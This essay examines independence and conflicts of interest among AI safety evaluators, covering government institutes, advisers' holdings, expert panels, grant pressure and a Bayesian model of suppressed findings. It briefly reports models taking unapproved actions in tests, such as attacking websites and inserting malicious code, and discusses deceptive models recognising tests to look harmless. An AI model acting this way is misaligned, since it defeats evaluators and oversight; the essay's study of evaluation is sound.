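The UK's AI Security Institute opened in 2023. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Coefficient Giving's single grant to Redwood Research in 2025 would cover the American centre's budget for more than three and a half years.

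| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
| Place in government | Directorate of a ministry | Unit of the Commerce Department, with growing ties to the White House |
| How it gets unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Head in November 2026 | Henry de Zoete | An acting director, who also runs its parent institute |
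| Publication | Continuing | Stopped |

The American centre has also lost much of its leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

In 2024 the American institute released tests of unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models, which it had carried out with the British institute. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI. The finding may well be right, but if a government publishes tests of a rival country's models and withholds those of its own companies' models, readers will get a distorted picture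 even if every test is honest. Choosing which results to publish can bias the evidence in the same way as a sponsor's choice of researchers.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. These accounts all rely on unnamed sources. Supporters say the change could bring the centre more money and attention, and a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Both could happen, because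 working closely with the president would give the centre more influence when he likes its findings but leave it less protected when he dislikes them.

The new name comes from an order Trump signed in late September. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order directs agencies to say "Super Intelligence" because the term better reflects the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The change is small, but the body that looks for faults in these products now has to use a name the president chose to promote them.

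### What the British institute may publish

The British institute has published findings unfavourable to AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unapproved actions during tests, such as attacking websites and trying to insert malicious code. On 30 November it published a letter saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports.

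The letter is good evidence that the institute can criticise the industry, but not that it can criticise the government. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the institute to publish the letter. He had made AI safety the main theme of Britain's G20 presidency, and the letter supported his case. A harder test would be publishing a report that a system the government had just bought was unsafe. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of a ministry, so it has no separate legal standing to insist on publishing such a report.

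The institute's accountability to Parliament is also weak. Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away. This may have been ordinary disorganisation in a busy summer, but a legal duty to answer to Parliament would have given the institute more reason to avoid it.

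Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that the institute could help British firms that test AI become trusted suppliers, in an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that this would need a wider mandate. It would also give the institute a stake in the success of the firms it was vetting, much as the Commission has a stake in a successful European AI industry. One way to limit this conflict of interest is to leave certification to the UK Accreditation Service, as they propose, and to stop institute staff who advise a firm from assessing it.

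They also think the institute should avoid becoming a research funder, mainly so it doesn't overstretch its technical staff. It already runs the Alignment Project, the pooled fund whose contributors include companies it tests, and that tie is a second reason to move the fund elsewhere.

### Seventeen days without new American models

Because the British institute tests models by agreement, it can lose access without anyone breaking a law. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them.

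The report of the request to withhold models from the UK agency is well supported. A senior American official defended the request to Politico, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports the American official as saying that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Some headlines overstated the evidence, though, because this was a request and not a legal ban, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI withheld anything.

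The only withheld model publicly known is Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. De Zoete had told a parliamentary committee about it earlier in September, before the Politico story. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that his institute still had long-standing arrangements to test models from major developers. The institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic's explanation is consistent with the White House request, but also with the company having decided by itself to start with American customers.

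On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real gap may have been longer, at least for Mythos 5.1. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

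The institute therefore needs a company's permission and, in practice, needs that company's government not to object. A developer with large American contracts has a strong reason to grant a White House request. Cairncross runs the office that reportedly made this request, and he reportedly co-manages the American centre with one other man. An official who helps to run one country's tester could therefore influence what a rival tester is allowed to see.

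Parliament could solve part of the problem by making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would stop a company from refusing tests for commercial reasons, but it wouldn't reach a model that the company sells only to American customers, which is how Anthropic described Mythos 5.1. In *AI Security Institute*, Clark (2025), then a technology minister, was asked whether the institute would get statutory powers and replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that after Narayan's speech the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that he had offered no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

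### Waivers for advisers with investments

American law makes it a crime for federal officials to work on a particular matter that affects their own finances. The government can waive the rule if it judges the interest so small that it is unlikely to affect the official's work. A version of the rule covers "special government employees", outsiders who serve at most 130 days a year and can keep their private jobs.

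David Sacks, the venture capitalist who later questioned METR's independence, had this status while he advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. He received a waiver for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI that July, after he and his firm sold some of their holdings. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings listed most of those companies as makers of software or hardware. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules and that the job had cost him money.

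Both sides may be right on the facts, because the answer depends on what counts as an AI company. A single policy, such as blocking state AI laws, can raise the value of hundreds of stakes that each look too small to matter. A waiver would be easier to judge if its published text included the combined value of the official's remaining holdings and the decisions the official must still stay out of.

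### Cooling-off rules

Former senior officials in the United States may not lobby their old department for a year, and they may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, such as a contract. The rules still allow them to take jobs at AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025 within months of leaving. For one year, new officials normally stay out of matters that involve a former employer. President Biden extended this to two years for his appointees, and Trump revoked the longer period on his first day back in office.

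Strict limits on hiring from AI companies would make a public tester much weaker. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and in 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Few people without such experience could have built the institute's tests. A strict rule would be better applied to shares that staff still hold in those companies, as with private evaluators.

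Britain had its own dispute over an adviser in September 2026. Matt Clifford advised two prime ministers, was the main author of the national plan for AI, and chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. He accepted a job at Anthropic managing its relations with governments outside the United States, and planned to keep the ARIA post. McDonald (2026), the science minister, set out the dates in a letter to MPs:

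- 31 July: officials learn of the job.
- August: the ministry agrees conditions that would let Clifford stay as chair.
- 2 September: the public learns of the job.
- 6 September: Clifford resigns as chair, saying he doesn't want to distract from ARIA's work.
- 6 November: his transition period ends.

The conditions lasted about a month in private and four days in public. They were fairly standard. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and Anthropic could not use what he learned at ARIA. For the transition, the ministry also required reports every two weeks and banned new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic.

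In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked whether a conflict of interest could ever be too significant for recusal to resolve. Clifford's conflict probably was, because much of ARIA's research involves AI and a chair influences the agenda and senior appointments as well as individual votes. The transition terms also covered only decisions that might give Anthropic a "disproportionate" benefit, so he could still take part in one that helped every large developer equally. The ban on partnerships put part of the burden on ARIA, which had done nothing wrong.

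No one has shown that Clifford misused his position, and he may have expected the conditions to be enough. But the ministry could have avoided the row by requiring him to choose between the jobs before either became public. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked the government to publish its assessment and to say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies.

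Moves from government to technology companies are common. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, went to Meta in 2018. More recently, the former prime minister Rishi Sunak took advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic, and the former chancellor George Osborne joined OpenAI. Cooling-off rules in Britain, as in America, mostly restrict lobbying and do little to stop companies from benefiting from what a former adviser knows. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy called that knowledge a huge advantage for the company, according to the Greek site Dnews.

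### NIST and the RAND dispute

In late 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI gave NIST a long list of tasks but no extra money, so it looked for outside help. It planned to make research awards through its new AI institute, and the think tank RAND was among the expected recipients. Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft the executive order and had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

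On 14 December, Democratic and Republican leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST's director, objecting that the agency had announced no public competition for the awards. They also complained that AI safety research was often "self-referential", meaning that its authors mostly cited each other and seldom faced outside reviewers. NIST responded that it was exploring a competitive process.

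RAND was a plausible choice because it has long experience of security research for the government, and its grants from Open Philanthropy don't show that its work was slanted. Its role in drafting the order is a greater concern, because an organisation that helps to write an agency's instructions shouldn't then receive the money to carry them out without competing for it. An open call for proposals would have resolved that objection, even if RAND had won.

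In February 2024 NIST set up a consortium of more than 200 organisations to advise the institute. This avoided favouring one think tank, but the members included the large AI companies. An agency with little money has to rely on outside expertise, and most of the organisations that can provide it have an interest in the result.

### Rules for expert panels

Governments also appoint panels of scientists to tell them what is known about AI. Three of the main panels handle conflicts of interest quite differently.

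| | EU AI Act's scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses members? | The European Commission | The chair, Yoshua Bengio, leads the writers, and governments nominate an advisory panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who is excluded? | Anyone who is not independent of AI providers | Nobody as a class, and companies may comment on drafts | UN staff, and a third member with the same nationality or employer |
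| What must members declare? | Their interests, in a public declaration | Names and affiliations appear in the report | Financial, professional and personal conflicts |

The EU has the strictest rule because its panel has the most power. Its members (up to 60) can formally warn the Commission's AI Office about a dangerous model, and the warning can lead to an investigation. A member who favoured a company could spare it an investigation by not giving a warning. But the AI Act doesn't say how independent members must be, so the Commission has to decide, as regulators do under the Digital Services Act, whether a company grant disqualifies a professor. The public declarations let outsiders see what it decided.

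Company employees can sit on the UN panel if they disclose their ties, so disclosure matters more there than in Brussels. This makes the absence of members' declarations from the panel's preliminary report of 2026 a more serious failing. The limit of two members per country guards against a powerful government filling the panel with people who favour its own industry.

The International AI Safety Report shows how a panel can depend on a government without anyone interfering. Its writers have the final say over the text, but Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and the institute needs companies' permission to test their models. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, also runs LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI with money from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. That role and funding should be declared beside his name, though they don't weaken the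 report's evidence, which anyone can check through its references.

None of the three sets of rules specifically addresses dependence on a state. A scientist whose laboratory survives on grants from one ministry is tied to that funder as strongly as a scientist with a company grant is tied to the company, and governments are among the parties assessed in such reports.

### Grants as a means of pressure

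The US government has used research funding to put pressure on universities since 2025. In March 2025 it cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University, citing antisemitism on campus. Columbia later agreed to pay more than $200 million in a settlement that restored most of the funding. In April the government froze $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard, hours after the university rejected demands about its hiring, admissions and the political views on campus. A federal judge ruled in September that the freeze was illegal and partly retaliation for Harvard's speech, and the government appealed. Many of the scientists who lost money worked on subjects unrelated to the dispute.

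The government has also discouraged work on particular subjects. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its new agreement with its consortium and asked for work on "reducing ideological bias". In April the National Science Foundation said it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation, and it ended more than a thousand grants, many of them on misinformation or diversity. In its July AI plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

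Every government sets research priorities, and a new one may reasonably change them. Cancelling work that has already passed peer review, or punishing a whole university for its opinions, is more harmful because scientists then start to guess what else might offend the government.

Older evidence suggests how researchers respond to political pressure. In 2003 a conservative group gave members of Congress a list of scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health, mostly for research on sex or drug use. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 of these scientists. About half said they now removed controversial words from the titles and abstracts of their proposals, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics, even though officials had not cancelled their grants. Because these scientists had been singled out, the shares among all researchers were surely lower.

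Kempner's figures are also a reason not to measure the effect on AI research by counting words. If "fairness" disappears from abstracts, some researchers have abandoned the subject and others have only renamed it. Researchers who drop a topic out of caution also have nothing to disclose, since a paper on a safer subject carries the same acknowledgement to the National Science Foundation as it would have before.

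British ministers have also used funding as a threat. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, which had a five-year public grant of £100 million. He wanted it to concentrate on defence and national security, and said its long-term funding could be reviewed. Its chief executive resigned that September, after staff complained about how the institute was run. Ministers may be right that Britain needs more AI research on defence, but the institute's researchers now know that work on health or the environment is riskier.

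### Protections against political pressure

A multi-year grant protects a researcher only if the funder can't cancel it or has already paid. In the cases above, Harvard's frozen grants covered several years, and the Turing's grant had years left to run. Payment in advance is the stronger protection, and a small laboratory may find it worth accepting a smaller grant to get it.

Peer review keeps officials from choosing projects, provided they accept its results. In August 2025 Trump ordered agencies to have political appointees review new grants, to treat peer reviewers' recommendations as advisory, and to write terms that let the government end a grant for convenience. Each change can be defended as democratic control of public money, but together they remove most of the protection that peer review gave to unpopular subjects. To restore that protection, a funder could let appointees choose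 the broad programmes and leave the individual awards to scientists, as the Health Effects Institute does with its sponsors.

Courts can help when grants are cancelled, but they are slow. Harvard waited almost five months for a ruling. A large university can keep paying salaries for that long, but a group of three postdoctoral researchers usually can't. In August 2025 the Supreme Court also indicated that many claims over cancelled grants belong in a court that mainly awards money and rarely orders an agency to resume a project.

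The best model for a public tester may be Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's economic forecasts. A 2011 Act requires it to publish its work and gives it complete discretion over its judgements and a right to the official information it needs. The Treasury cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a parliamentary committee. Giving the AI Security Institute the same terms would make clear that it could publish a finding the prime minister disliked. But the institute might lose some influence, since ministers listen more readily to their own directorates than to outside bodies. Companies may also be more willing to share secrets with a small team inside government.

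A statute protects independence only if the courts are willing to enforce it. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although its founding law allows a president to remove them only for cause. The same legal protection might have been just as weak for an American AI tester.

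## Judging whether a separation works

Even a legal guarantee of independence can fail, so anyone who relies on an evaluator, a fund or an expert panel should check its record as well as its rules. The most informative part of the record is what happened after the body reached a finding that its funder, or the company under test, disliked.

### Signs to look for

| Sign | Where to look | How it can mislead |
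| --- | --- | --- |
| The body publishes unfavourable findings | Past reports, set beside what the company had claimed | A finding can contradict the company and still suit it |
| Critics keep their funding and access | The contract after a harsh report, set beside the one before | Access can also shrink for ordinary reasons |
| The body explains redactions | A note of what is missing, why, and which conclusions depend on it | A good explanation doesn't replace the evidence |
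| The body finds its own ties | Whether its disclosure came before the press story | A body that searches hard will list more ties than one that doesn't |
| The paying party can't choose its judge | Who picked the evaluator, its staff and its questions | A company can give up the first choice and keep the others |

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how hard some of these signs are to read. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public report "overall understates" how much the company's work was speeding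 up.

Both findings publicly contradict Anthropic, which counts in METR's favour. But METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which may have pleased investors who were about to be offered its shares. A finding that delayed a release or drove away customers would be a better test of METR's independence.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the main report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder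 to check. He said Anthropic made them because the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

METR's explanation is about as good as an explanation can be, but outsiders still can't check the conclusions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends enough openness for readers to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. METR shared enough for readers to judge the limits but couldn't share enough for others to repeat the evaluation.

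The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* describes evaluators as subordinates who depend on developers for access. METR's dealings with OpenAI partly test that view, because OpenAI invited METR back after METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack embarrassed the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that the new work will be narrower than METR proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.) The narrower scope is weak evidence of punishment, because evaluators usually ask for more than they expect to get. It would be stronger evidence if the scope were also narrower than METR had last time.

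A company can also influence its assessors by choosing what they test. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems they find before publication. Allowing time to close a security hole is reasonable, but the contract should set a deadline, and the report should describe the system as the assessors found it, before any repairs.

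### How much a favourable report is worth

Suppose a reader thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and a careful evaluator clears 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. The easiest way to work out what the evaluator's approval means is to imagine 200 systems, 100 of each kind.

1. The evaluator approves 90 of the safe systems and 20 of the unsafe ones, which makes 110 approvals.
2. Of those 110 systems, 90 are safe. Approval therefore raises the reader's belief in safety from 50% to 90 ÷ 110, or about 82%.
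3. The evaluator has unfavourable findings on the other 10 safe systems and 80 unsafe ones. Now suppose the developer gets half of these suppressed, and the evaluator issues an approval instead.
4. That adds 5 safe systems and 40 unsafe ones to the approvals, so the evaluator now approves 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones.
5. There are now 155 approvals, of which 95 are for safe systems. Approval raises belief in safety only to 95 ÷ 155, or about 61%.

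The general formula, which is Bayes' rule, is

belief after approval = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the belief before the report, a is the share of safe systems that get approval and b is the share of unsafe ones that do.

| Case | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Belief after approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing suppressed | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| A quarter of unfavourable findings become approvals | 92.5% | 40% | 70% |
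| Half become approvals | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| All become approvals | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Nothing suppressed, but half the unsafe systems that would have failed recognise the test | 90% | 60% | 60% |

The last row matters because some AI models can tell when someone is testing them and behave better. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive system with this ability could look harmless in a test and act differently in use. If half of these systems fool an honest evaluator, readers learn about as little from its reports as from those of an evaluator that suppresses half its bad news.

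The 90% and 20% are invented, and nobody knows the true rates for any AI evaluator. The result also depends on the reader's starting belief. A reader who started at 90% confidence would move to 98% with the honest evaluator and 93% with the compromised one, while a reader who started at 10% would move to 33% and 15%, respectively. A reader who started at 50% and didn't know about the suppression would end up 82% confident when the evidence supports only 61%.

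The example assumes that the developer suppresses the same share of correct and mistaken criticisms. If it only corrected mistaken criticisms of safe systems, the evaluator would approve all 100 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones, so 83% of approved systems would be safe, slightly more than before. This is a good reason to let developers check a draft for factual errors, as long as the evaluator decides which corrections to accept.

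The calculation also assumes that suppressed findings turn into approvals. If they disappear instead, an approved system still has an 82% chance of being safe. Only 5 of the 45 systems whose reports disappear are safe, so a reader who knows that an evaluation took place but never sees a report should put the chance of safety at 11%, the same as if an unfavourable report had been published.

Readers can use silence this way only if they know an evaluation took place. Transluce announced its pilot at OpenAI weeks before it was due to start, so readers would notice a missing report. They can't learn anything from silence about OpenAI's internal-only models, though, because Transluce has to stay silent about those either way.

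In principle, a long record could reveal suppression. If half the systems were safe and half unsafe, the honest evaluator would publish unfavourable reports on 45% of them, and the compromised one on 22.5%. But an honest evaluator would still publish two or fewer unfavourable reports out of ten about 10% of the time. Few AI evaluators have published even ten comparable reports.

### An invented evaluator

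Northgate is a fictional non-profit with a budget of $8 million a year. A foundation that owns shares in Arden, a fictional AI developer, gives $4.8 million and decides each year whether to renew the grant. A government contract provides $1.2 million, and many small donors give the rest.

Arden has picked Northgate to spend six weeks assessing Arden's next model. Arden doesn't pay Northgate, but gives it free use of its models, which would cost $900,000 a year at list price. Northgate uses a third of that to test Arden's models and the rest for its everyday engineering. Four people will do the assessment. The leader left Arden 14 months ago and still owns $300,000 of its shares, and a second member is discussing a job at Arden. A third left a rival six years ago and has sold their shares in it, and the fourth has no ties.

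| Tie | Verdict | Cheapest repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job talks with Arden | Unacceptable | Replace that person on this assessment |
| The leader's Arden shares | Serious | The leader explains Arden's systems but doesn't write the conclusions until the shares are sold |
| Old job at a rival | Minor | Disclose it |
| Foundation with Arden shares | Moderate, mostly because of the yearly renewal | A three-year grant, paid in advance |
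| Government contract | Minor here, serious if Northgate tests a system the same ministry uses | Disclose it, and turn down that kind of test |
| Free model use for everyday work | Serious | Arden commits the $600,000 a year in writing for two years before the test starts |
| Arden may redact "any non-public information" | Serious | A closed list of reasons, and a note of which conclusions each redaction affects |
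| Arden picks Northgate and has promised nothing about later models | The most serious | One contract covering the next three models, signed before the first report |

Most of these repairs cost little, because the foundation and Arden would mainly pay or promise earlier what they already expected to give. The last repair is only partial, since Arden would still have chosen Northgate once. To remove that problem, a regulator or a pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose would have to make the choice instead.

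Northgate's record doesn't settle much either. Two of its ten published reports were unfavourable. That is suspiciously few if half the systems it tested were unsafe. But if only a fifth were, an honest evaluator with the error rates above would publish between two and three unfavourable reports on average.

Before the repairs, a reader might guess that these ties would turn a quarter of bad findings into approvals, and so put 70% confidence in an approval instead of 82%. That guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two. After the repairs, a reader could reasonably rely on Northgate for the specific claims it tested, but not cite it as an independent opinion on Arden's safety in general.

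### Common errors

People often judge each tie separately and miss the total. The university policy in MIT (2017) defines an "aggregate" that adds up everything a person receives from one source, including pay, travel and shares. Doing the same for Northgate would list the shares, job talks, free model use and prospect of the next contract together as ties to Arden, even though Northgate's accounts would show no income from Arden.

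In-kind support is easy to overlook for the same reason. If Northgate had a 50% chance of losing $600,000 of everyday model use after a harsh report, its expected loss under the earlier dependence calculation would be $300,000. If the foundation had a 5% chance of ending its $4.8 million grant, the expected loss would be $240,000. These probabilities are also invented, but a small tie to the company under test can matter more than a large tie to a donor.

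The most common mistake is probably to treat disclosure as a cure. If Northgate disclosed that it was discussing a job with its evaluator, the evaluator would still want the job. Disclosing redactions doesn't solve the problem either, as the Anthropic report showed. With redactions, it would be better for someone outside the company, such as a second evaluator or a government institute, to read the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports the conclusions.

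The opposite mistake is to treat any tie as proof of bias. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, the university can often manage a conflict without stopping the research, although some conflicts must be eliminated. METR published findings that contradicted Anthropic even though it had received free tokens and its evaluator had been in talks about a job. That doesn't show the ties were harmless, since a team without them might have gone further. But anyone who claims the ties decided the result has to explain why it wasn't milder.

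Wide access also does not guarantee good evidence, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). In their six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, researchers from METR and Redwood had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. At Anthropic, METR had about 11 weeks of internal data as well as interviews with staff, but much of the redacted evidence still had several plausible interpretations.

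Access does matter. The forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argues that an evaluator should get somewhat deeper access than users, because its failure to find a danger is then stronger evidence that users won't find one either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of the finished model miss what happens earlier, while the company uses the model internally. In the calculation, access helps only if it reduces the 20% of unsafe systems that the evaluator wrongly clears. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports, two questions from her graduate-school journal club. A log of ten thousand conversations may support a claim about how often a model lied in those conversations, but not a claim about whether it would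 sabotage its developer.

### The cost of excluding people from the industry

Excluding everyone who has worked for an AI company would make it harder for oversight groups to hire the experts they need, though it would be the simplest way to avoid ties. According to a forum post by elizabethbarnes on behalf of METR, developers' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of how the models were trained. METR therefore needs people who might otherwise work for the developers, and it competes with those companies for staff.

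The same formula gives a rough estimate of what is lost by excluding people with industry experience. Suppose a team without it still clears 90% of safe systems but also clears 40% of unsafe ones, compared with 20% for the experienced team. Its approval raises belief in safety from 50% to 69%. The experienced team's approval raises it further, unless that team's ties turn more than a quarter of its unfavourable findings into approvals. On these figures, excluding experienced people makes sense only if their ties are very damaging or their experience adds little.

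The comparison omits two arguments for excluding people with industry experience. Readers may not believe the experienced team even if it is honest, and its members may share the blind spots of the companies that trained them. Neither problem requires a complete ban. An evaluator could have former employees look for problems and people from outside the industry write the conclusions, and it could refuse anyone who still owns shares in an AI company or is negotiating a job with one. This would rule out far fewer candidates than a ban on industry experience.
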